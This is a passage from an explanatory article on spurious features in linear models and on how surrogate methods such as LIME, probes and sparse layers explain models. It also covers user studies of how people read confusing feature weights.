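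| Enlarging a model when exceptions are rare but count as much as common cases | Rises | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Enlarging a model when groups are the same size | Usually falls | Sagawa and colleagues |

A model is most likely to rely on a spurious feature when that feature is easier to use than the core features. For a neural network, the easier feature may be a simpler visual pattern, such as colour. For a linear model, it is one with little noise and a nearly linear relationship with the outcome. A core feature with a curved effect can be hard for a linear model to use, even if people find it obvious.

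Exceptions in the training data raise the error of a model that relies on the shortcut, but only if the model cannot memorise them. A linear regression with a few dozen features and thousands of records has little capacity to do so. The main risk for such a model is that it leaves out a feature or a curved relationship, and a better fit usually helps with the latter. A linear model with more features than records can fit every exception, so its perfect training score is little evidence of which features it relies on.

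The mathematical results on memorising exceptions and stopping early apply directly to linear classifiers, and the experiments found similar patterns in neural networks. The TinyBERT result is harder to apply to linear models, because a larger network can learn new combinations of its inputs, while a linear model can only weight the features it receives. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and their networks are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer systems.

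*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in linear regression with a penalty on large weights, there is a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test error on data from the same source. It measures reliance by keeping the spurious part of each input, replacing the core part, and calculating how strongly the output still varies with the original label. An analyst who chooses the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error may therefore be choosing a model that relies more on the spurious feature.

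## Linear models fitted to explain another model

Researchers also use linear models to explain more complex ones, such as neural networks. They fit the linear model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's outputs instead of to real outcomes, and read its weights as an explanation. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the complex model. A surrogate with low fidelity can mislead readers even when the complex model predicts well.

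### How LIME works

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a new surrogate for every prediction. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight of $\pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy $z$ and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood.
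4. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, with one feature per word that equals 1 if the copy contains the word and 0 if not.
5. Show the user the words and their weights.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model and $z'$ lists the 0/1 features of copy $z$. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the surrogate to $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso and then calculates their weights by least squares. For images, it replaces words with patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out.

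Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits. First, the simplified features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no set of patches can explain a model that calls a photo "retro" because the whole image is sepia. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

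### The width of the neighbourhood

The earlier example with temperature and illness shows why the width matters. Suppose a complex model has learned the true relationship, $f(x) = x^2$, and predicts a severity of 4 for a patient with a temperature of $x = 2$. The slope of the curve there is 4. A surrogate draws temperatures from the same standard normal distribution as the patients' and weights each one by $e^{-(x-2)^2/(2\nu^2)}$, where $\nu$ is the width. After weighting, the average temperature is $2/(1+\nu^2)$, and the best straight line has a slope of twice that average:

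| Width $\nu$ | Weight of temperature | R² against the model | Surrogate's prediction for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the neighbourhood has unlimited width, the surrogate gives no weight to the only feature the model uses. A narrow neighbourhood makes the surrogate more faithful, but only a few samples then have much influence on the fit, so the weights vary more between runs.

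LIME's standard version for tabular data divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. The surrogate's features then record only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the weights that a slightly simplified version gives when the complex model is linear. Each weight is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature, but the proportion differs between features and depends on the kernel width.

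In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, the model is $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the data contain eight other features that the model does not use. With a width of 1, the surrogate's weights are about 11.4 and −4.1, and the unused features get zero apart from sampling noise. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight also disappears. This happens when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the case's bin. The samples above and below the bin then balance out, so the average prediction is the same inside the bin as outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's prediction for the case itself generally has an error that more samples do not remove.

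*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the standard version of LIME for tabular data. The weight of a sample depends on how many of its $d$ features fall into a different bin from the case being explained, and the default kernel width is $\sqrt{0.75d}$. A sample in a different bin for every feature still has a weight of $e^{-2/3} = 0.51$, about half that of a sample in the same bin for every feature. The default explanation is therefore much less local than the method's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, suggests.

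As the width grows, the weight of a feature approaches

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(E[f \mid \text{same bin as the case}] - E[f]\Big)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. In the temperature example, the top bin starts at 0.67. If the samples follow the patients' distribution, the average prediction is 1.86 in that bin and 1 overall, so temperature gets a weight of 4/3 × 0.86 = +1.14. In the bin from 0 to 0.67, the average is 0.14 and the weight is −1.14. Patients with temperatures of 0.66 and 0.68 have almost the same predicted severity, 0.44 and 0.46, but their explanations have opposite signs. Garreau and von Luxburg describe this behaviour in general terms: explanations are stable within a bin but can change completely at its edge.

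They also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's weights make sense for linear models and simple trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the weights for smooth models resemble integrated gradients added up over each patch.

### Two errors in one explanation

People who use a surrogate to learn about the world face two separate errors:

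$$\underbrace{y - g}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(y - f)}_{\text{model against world}} + \underbrace{(f - g)}_{\text{surrogate against model}}$$

Either error can make a spurious feature appear in the explanation. In the earlier example, $s$ was an index of how many tests the doctors ordered, and a linear model without the curve predicted severity as $0.5 + 0.5s$. A perfect surrogate of that model has the same formula. But so does a linear surrogate of the correct model, $x^2$, if an analyst fits it to the real patients with $x$ and $s$ as features:

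| Model being explained | Surrogate | R² of surrogate against model | R² of model against outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 + 0.5s$ | $0.5 + 0.5s$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x^2$ | $0.5 + 0.5s$ | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the model relies on testing, as the explanation shows, and someone should repair the model. In the second row, the model ignores testing, and the dependence shown in the explanation is an artifact of the surrogate. The two explanations are identical, so a reader needs to know the surrogate's fidelity to tell the two cases apart. The newsgroup classifier belongs with the first row because it did use "Posting".

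The invented weight grows as the surrogate fits worse. If the analyst weights the real patients by how close their temperature is to 2, the results are:

| Width $\nu$ | Weight of temperature | Weight of testing | R² against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mechanism is the same as for a missing curve, except that the linear model is fitted to the complex model's output instead of the outcome. It occurs only if testing and temperature are related in the data used to fit the surrogate. Standard LIME avoids it by sampling every feature independently, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that features the model doesn't use then get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But LIME then queries the model about combinations that may never occur, such as a patient with a dangerous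 fever and no tests, where the model's output may mean little.

### Activation patterns for local surrogates

Independent sampling does not keep suppressors out of an explanation, because the model really does use them. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, address this with a method called PatternLocal, which turns a surrogate's weights into a local activation pattern. It first fits a surrogate with LIME or a similar method. It then applies the surrogate to real training cases, weights them by their closeness to the case, and calculates

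$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the surrogate's output and $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. Using the surrogate's output instead of the true outcome keeps the explanation tied to the model.

In the paper's example, the features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are signals and $d$ is a disturbance. The label depends only on whether the signals have the same sign. A model can recover the product of the signals as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so it needs $x_3$ even though $x_3$ is unrelated to the label. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 3$, the slopes of this product are 3, 1 and −2. If the signals and the disturbance each have variance 1, multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the full dataset gives 3, 1 and 0, so the suppressor $x_3$ is assigned no importance.

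The paper claims this result for any weighting that depends only on distance, but such a weighting changes the covariances. With normally distributed data and a Gaussian weighting of width 1, the pattern is proportional to 1.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The suppressor's value shrinks from 67% of the size of $x_1$'s to 25%, but doesn't disappear. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the pattern nearly equals the original weights. PatternLocal therefore removes suppressors best when the neighbourhood is wide, which is also when a linear surrogate of a curved model is least faithful.

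Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on images of simple shapes in noise. On the non-linear tasks, it located the shapes better than the other explanation methods. But when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, plain edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the model at all, so a high score here, as in the earlier benchmark of 64-pixel images, is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model. The method also needs representative training data near the case being explained, and inputs that are aligned, as standardised medical scans are.

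### Explanations that match the prediction exactly

In the temperature example, the surrogate of width 2 predicts 2.2 for a patient for whom the model outputs 4. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) rule out such mismatches by requiring the contributions to add up to the model's exact output for the case being explained. They also code every feature as +1 or −1 and allow at most $k$ nonzero weights.

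In one example, a model gives a loan applicant an interest rate of 8%. The explanation has a weight of −0.03 for a low debt ratio and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years. The applicant has a low debt ratio, which contributes −0.03, but does not have ten years of credit history, which contributes +0.11. The contributions add up to 0.08, or 8%.

They measure an explanation's quality by what they call the relevance error. For a classifier, this is the probability that a case with the same weighted sum as the explained case gets a different decision. If an explanation of a loan approval has a relevance error of 0.02, the model would reject 2% of the applicants that the explanation treats as equivalent. For numerical outputs, the measure uses squared differences. The relevance error is very hard to minimise directly, so they instead minimise the fidelity error, which is the average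 squared difference between surrogate and model across the neighbourhood.

The two errors are connected. In their neighbourhood, each feature keeps its value with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, where a larger $\sigma$ means that the samples stay closer to the case. All $k$ features in the explanation therefore keep their values with a probability of $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, and the weighted sum is then unchanged. Cases with an unchanged sum make up at least this share of the neighbourhood, which limits how much larger their average error can be:

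$$\text{relevance error} \leq (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \cdot \text{fidelity error}$$

For five features, the factor is 32 if $\sigma$ is 0 and 1.9 if $\sigma$ is 2, so the guarantee is useful only for fairly local explanations.

In the experiments, LIME stayed within the limit on the number of features but did not reproduce the model's prediction for the case. It sometimes had a lower fidelity error because it did not have to match that prediction, while the new methods consistently had a lower relevance error. Matching the prediction is not enough, since many unsuitable sets of weights also add up to the predicted value. Like any measure that compares a surrogate with its model, the relevance error cannot detect whether the model is wrong about the world.

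### From explanations to claims about the world

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42% clearly treated the explanations as facts about the data, for example by saying that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, and another 15% were ambiguous. Since 91% of the papers used SHAP and 14% used LIME, most of these claims probably rested on Shapley values rather than LIME's weights.

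In a simulation of 5,000 loan applications with a known linear rule for approval, a neural network got 86% of the held-out decisions right. For one married applicant, the Shapley value of being married was negative, although marriage slightly raises the chance of approval under the rule. The network may have learned the wrong sign, or the Shapley value may not reflect what the network learned. Marriage has a weight of only 0.1 in the rule, compared with 5 for the credit score, so a network could get its sign wrong and still predict well.

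The same explanation ranked late payments first, although the credit score has the largest weight in the rule. This is partly because a Shapley value, unlike a weight, depends on how far the feature is from its average, and this applicant had no late payments, compared with an average of 12. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each Shapley value by that distance. For a linear model, this gives back the weight if the features are filled in independently.

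Across 100 applicants, LIME did better than SHAP at recovering the signs, the ranking and the most important features, but neither did well. The researchers had turned off LIME's binning to improve its explanations. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data, but that those hypotheses then need separate tests.

### The linear layer of a neural network

Many neural networks end with a linear model that weights the features computed by earlier layers to produce the output. Reading its weights involves no surrogate error because the model is part of the network, but it may use thousands of unnamed features.

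Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer with one that uses far fewer features. They fitted it with the elastic net, which combines the penalties of ridge and the lasso. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, 20 to 30 features per category were enough, instead of 2,048. They then tested how much of each layer's accuracy came from its largest weights:

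| Task | Final layer | All features | Largest weights only | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (10 largest) | Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photos (10 largest) | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment (5 largest) | Original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment (5 largest) | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the original sentiment layer, the five features with the largest weights do little better than guessing, and the layer works almost as well without them. A reader would therefore learn very little about the layer's predictions from a list of its top features, even though every weight on the list is correct.

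The sparse layers were also easier for people to follow. Online workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed category, then picked which of three photos they thought the model would match most strongly to that category. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original. Random guessing would give 33%.

The researchers used sparse layers to look for spurious features. One language model had been trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of a toxic comment, but its sparse layer showed that it now treated them as signs of a harmless one. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments led the sparse version to label 74% of them non-toxic and the original version 62%, so the sparse layer had revealed a fault in the original network too. In the photo models, workers identified features that responded to an object's surroundings,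 such as a chain-link fence behind a baseball player.

For more than 30% of the photos that the sparse model misclassified, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. That feature could be different for each photo. Workers who did not know the categories said the feature behind the wrong answer was visible in about 71% of the misclassified photos they saw, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Many of these errors therefore came from features that people could also see in the photo.

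### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a property of a text or image from a network's internal features. Its accuracy shows that the features contain information related to the property, but not that the network uses that information. A probe can also rely on a spurious feature of its own training data.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. They used nine collections of texts in seven languages and scored the probes' agreement with human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.587 on held-out texts from the same collections but 0.379 on a collection left out of training. The probes' lead over a model that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words also shrank, from 0.141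 to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features such as topic, language and task type, which are linked to proficiency within each collection. Non-linear probes failed in the same way, so the linearity of the probes was not the main cause. Some of the drop may also come from differences in how people rated the collections, since even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would disagree with a stricter set of raters.

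Safety researchers want to use probes to detect harmful requests to language models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes kept similar accuracy when moved from a base model to two models derived from it. The probes clearly outperformed word-based detection on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another, so the paper advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false alarms on their own data.

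## How people read weights that make no sense to them

The second half of the claim is that people find explanations based on spurious features hard to understand. A direct test would compare how well people understand the spurious and reliable features of the same model. Researchers have instead measured whether people notice a spurious feature, whether seeing the weights improves their decisions, and whether they can explain why a feature predicts the outcome.

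### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that recognised wolves by snow. They picked 20 training photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that contributed most to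 each prediction, and answered the questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly all the students understood the spurious feature once they saw it, which is a clear counterexample to the claim. The size of the effect is less certain because no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had already suspected the background without help.

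The logistic regression's features were the outputs of an early layer of a neural network, and none of them was called "snow". A list of their weights would have meant nothing to the students. They could understand the explanation because LIME highlighted a part of the photo.

In another experiment, online workers with no training in machine learning tried to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". Each worker saw ten posts, each with ten important words marked, and chose words to delete. Ten workers did the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new workers continued from each resulting classifier, so the last round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages that the researchers used as a test, although the workers did not know about those pages. The workers also largely agreed on what to delete. Of about 200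 words chosen for deletion, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

These workers removed words whose meaning had nothing to do with religion. They could do this without knowing why "Posting" predicted atheism, and it worked because many of the words they removed were unreliable.

### Faults that people were not looking for

Other experiments on images had less encouraging results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs, using photos in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its importance, correctly gave weight to the background.

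The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The maps came from three methods: the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; and integrated gradients. The median ratings were:

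| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who rated the model that relied on the background said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for this model as for the normal one.

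Participants were more certain in their judgments of the model with wrong labels, and they mostly cited its predictions as the reason. A model that relies on the background can be right about every photo a tester sees, so the odd-looking map is the only evidence of a problem. The students in the wolf experiment also had two wrong predictions to consider.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people need to know what to look for. They trained models to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

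Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or scores for how much the predictions depended on named concepts such as stripes. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. With it, only the concept scores appeared to help, and only for visible signals. Someone must also name a concept before it can be scored, so concept scores are better for confirming a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

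Part of the difficulty is that an explanation may not show that a model relies on a spurious signal. When the researchers compared explanations of images without the signal, they could not conclusively tell the faulty models from the normal ones. Attribution maps also highlighted signals that a normal model did not rely on.

Spurious features are easier to spot in a linear model when its features have names. Suppose one feature is 1 if an X-ray has a hospital tag and 0 if not. The tag's raw contribution is zero for every X-ray without a tag, so explanations of those cases would not reveal that the model uses the tag, but the list of weights would. This advantage disappears if the features are individual pixels, because then no single weight belongs to the tag.

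### Visible weights and large errors

People often assume that seeing how a model works helps them correct its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. The model used either all eight or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

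In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict for a new flat. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although accepting the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their price estimates had the largest errors.

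The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. The prediction was far too high. The bathroom weight probably partly reflects other things that flats with many bathrooms usually have and this one lacked. If so, the weight fails here the way a spurious feature fails in a new setting.

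Anyone who could see the weight had the information needed to spot the error, but those people generally corrected it less:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of large errors with visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates first | No significant difference |
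| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual flats | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the weights may have distracted people from the unusual flat. Second, participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights tended to guess high, which may have pulled their own estimate up. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the effect remained, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning supports the idea that people were distracted.

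The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, like the −30 in the earlier model of four flats. The researchers mention that people may have found this confusing or taken it for a mistake, but they did not test this. They measured how well people used the weights, and did not ask them whether a particular weight made sense.

### Guessing at fake reviews

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) studied weights that people find confusing. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A linear classifier with one weight per word correctly classified 86.3% of new reviews.

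The word "Chicago" was a strong sign that a hotel review was fake. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay are more likely to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Few readers would guess this reason from seeing the word highlighted.

The researchers first interviewed 16 graduate students, 12 of whom had learned the task from examples with the important words highlighted. All 12 were confused about why those words mattered and made up their own reasons to help them remember. Seven relied on memorising the words or matching patterns. One said he couldn't find "a rhyme or reason" for them.

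Three larger experiments followed, each with 480 online workers who judged 20 reviews each. After a short tutorial, people judged about 60% of the reviews correctly. Only two of the five tutorials were significantly better than no tutorial. Even so, 74% of the people who received a tutorial called it useful.

Accuracy rose above 70% when people also saw highlights while judging each review, with red for words that suggested a fake review and green for those that suggested a genuine one. Single-colour highlights, which marked the important words without showing which kind of review they suggested, gave no significant improvement.

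This pattern suggests that people were reading the colours rather than understanding the words. The colours show the signs of the classifier's weights, so someone can roughly work out its verdict by comparing the amounts of red and green, without knowing why "Chicago" is red. Telling people the verdict as well did not significantly improve their accuracy further, as we would expect if they could already mostly infer it from the colours.

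The last experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, which was more accurate (90.9%). People did better with the linear classifier's highlights, so a more accurate model does not necessarily give people a more useful explanation, although the two models differed in much more than accuracy.

### Reliable words that puzzle readers

A weight can also be confusing when the feature is reliable. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained a logistic regression for each of five categories of Amazon products, with 200,000 reviews per category. All five models had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on new reviews, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

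In these models, "problems" predicts praise because satisfied customers write that they have had no more problems. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a complaint because customers tend to mention the fit only when a part does not fit.

Qu and colleagues distinguish two causes of unintuitive features. A word may be predictive only because of oddities in a small training set, or it may reflect a real pattern that a reader cannot see from the word alone. They studied words of the second kind, and used only those whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

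Each of the 300 participants saw four unintuitive words, two that predicted praise and two that predicted complaints. For each word, they judged which of the two it predicted, listed situations in which someone might use it that way, and said whether a model should treat it as strong evidence. Those who had no help judged the prediction correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Only 25% both judged it correctly and agreed that the model should use the word.

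The other participants had one or two tools. They could see the shares of positive and negative reviews among those containing the word, 50 example reviews, or common phrases that contained it, such as "without any problems". The table shows which groups did significantly better than the group without help:

| Help | Better at judging the direction | Better at giving valid situations |
|---|---|---|
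| Shares | Yes | No |
| Examples | No | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | Yes |
| Examples and shares | Yes | No |
| Phrases and shares | Yes | Yes |

People who saw only the shares learned to accept the weight but not to explain it. They rated the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people who had no help did. None of the tools made people more confident in their judgments. Qu and colleagues warn that people who see only numbers may come to believe a model is doing the right thing without knowing why.

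The researchers used a language model to select words whose direction people would misjudge or be unsure about. They had first checked the language model's ratings against people's opinions of 600 words and found a correlation of 0.91. Because the words were selected this way, the results show how people deal with puzzling words, but not how many of the words in a linear model are puzzling.

In one of their examples, the word "minutes" predicts praise for car products, which buyers can install in minutes, and complaints about pet products, which break within minutes. A weight learned from one category is reliable for new reviews in that category but spurious and misleading in the other.

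### Invented reasons

Readers who do not know why a feature matters often make up a reason. Qu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as predictive of sentiment. Participants still came up with explanations for these words. Being able to think of a reason for a weight is therefore poor evidence that the weight is sound.

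Language models can also produce plausible reasons, and these reasons can be tested. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, returned to the Chicago hotel reviews. They fitted logistic regressions to ten different splits of the data and kept the 30 words that were among the strongest every time. They then asked four language models what patterns might explain these words, and got nine in total. The suggested explanation for "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium" was that fake reviews use general terms and well-known place or brand names, and for "street", "river" and "Michigan" that genuine reviews mention concrete locations and landmarks.

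The first test was whether the patterns helped the same language models spot fake reviews. All four improved, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points, and the best reached 69.6%. The test was lenient because it used the same reviews that the words came from.

Such conjectures need testing, because some apparently lead to worse predictions than having none. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 66.9% of the reviews without any patterns and 69.6% with patterns based on the predictive words. Its accuracy was lower than with no patterns when it came up with patterns from general knowledge (59.9%) or used patterns based on a sample of 60 reviews (62.7%).

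The researchers then tested the patterns on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. They trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews, using the words, the patterns or both as features. The counts below follow from the published scores:

| Features | Fakes detected (of 240) | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged (of 240) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 143 | 28 | 74.0% | 0.70 |
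| Patterns | 206 | 102 | 71.7% | 0.75 |
| Both | 160 | 26 | 77.9% | 0.75 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the patterns carry over to other cities better than the words do. The F1 scores support this, but the accuracies do not, since the model with only patterns made more mistakes overall. It detected more fakes largely because it flagged many more reviews. Adding the patterns to the words improved both scores, which is stronger evidence.

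Even this has another possible explanation. The researchers scored a review on a pattern by calculating how likely a language model would be to write that review if asked for one with the pattern. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so longer reviews generally get lower scores. The scores therefore reflect length as well as the pattern.

The pattern behind "Chicago", that fake reviews tend to name the city, has more direct support. When the researchers trained a classifier on reviews from the other three cities, the names of those cities replaced "Chicago" among the strongest signs of a fake.

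In a crowdsourced study of 220 people, those who had learned the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without help than those who had seen only the predictive words. In a smaller lab study, eight people judged reviews with the important words highlighted, and then with a pattern attached to each word. The highlighted words alone confused all eight, who tried to guess why those words mattered. With the patterns, all eight began to think about how the reviews were written instead of about single words.

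Seven of the eight participants accepted some patterns and rejected others, depending on whether the patterns matched their own ideas about fake reviews. The researchers see this as a sign of careful trust. But people who judge patterns this way may also reject a correct explanation because it surprises them, which is a problem when the purpose is to explain surprising weights.

### Spurious is not the same as puzzling

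Whether a feature is spurious and whether its weight makes sense to people are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Easy to understand | Puzzling |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | "great" predicts praise | "problems" predicts praise |
| Spurious | Snow predicts a wolf | "Posting" predicts atheism |

The claim that people find spurious features hard to understand fits "Posting" but not snow, and "problems" is puzzling without being spurious.

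The word "Chicago" is puzzling in any setting, but whether it is spurious depends on which hotels are being reviewed. It is a reliable sign of a fake in new reviews of Chicago hotels. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel it could instead be part of a specific comparison, which would make it a poor sign of a fake.

These examples show that neither property implies the other, but spurious features could still be puzzling more often than reliable ones. The experiments can't show whether they are, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose their wolf photos to create a spurious feature, and Qu and colleagues chose their words because they were puzzling. To find out, someone would have to test a random sample of a model's features in a new setting and separately ask people whether each feature's weight makes sense.

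### What a puzzling weight should lead a reader to suspect

How suspicious a reader should be depends on those unknown rates. Suppose a model has 1,000 influential words and 100 of them are spurious. Suppose also that half of the spurious words puzzle readers, compared with one in ten of the reliable words:

| | Puzzling | Not puzzling |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable | 90 | 810 |

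A puzzling word is then spurious 36% of the time (50 of 140), and any other word 6% of the time (50 of 860). Readers have good reason to check a puzzling word, but deleting every puzzling word would remove 90 useful ones and leave 50 spurious ones. If reliable words were puzzling as often as spurious ones, a reader's surprise would not help identify the spurious ones.

Some explanations for a puzzling weight are quick to check. The feature may be coded unexpectedly, such as 1 for "no balcony", or the weight may be smaller than its standard error. If the weight and the feature's own correlation with the outcome have opposite signs, the other features in the model caused the difference, as they did for the number of rooms. If the signs match, the surprising link is in the data itself, and the next step is to read some of the cases.

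For "problems", reading a few reviews reveals the phrase "no problems". The classifier could not use this phrase, because it had one feature per word and the researchers had removed very common words, which on standard lists include "no". Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose 200 reviews contain "problems", and reviews without the word are half positive and half negative:

| Wording | Positive | Negative |
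|---|---|---|
| "no problems" | 117 | 13 |
| "problems" without "no" | 7 | 63 |
| All reviews with "problems" | 124 | 76 |

A logistic regression with one feature for the word "problems" gives it a weight of ln(124/76) = +0.49. If the model also has a feature for the phrase "no problems", the weight of "problems" becomes ln(7/63) = −2.20, and the phrase gets +4.39. Both weights now have the sign people would expect.

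In this example, the original weight was puzzling because the model was too rigid to represent the phrase. The same rigidity can shift weight onto a proxy when a model cannot fit a curved relationship. A rigid model's weights can therefore confuse people even if none of its features is spurious. The model may still fit well overall, since the real classifiers scored at least 0.90.

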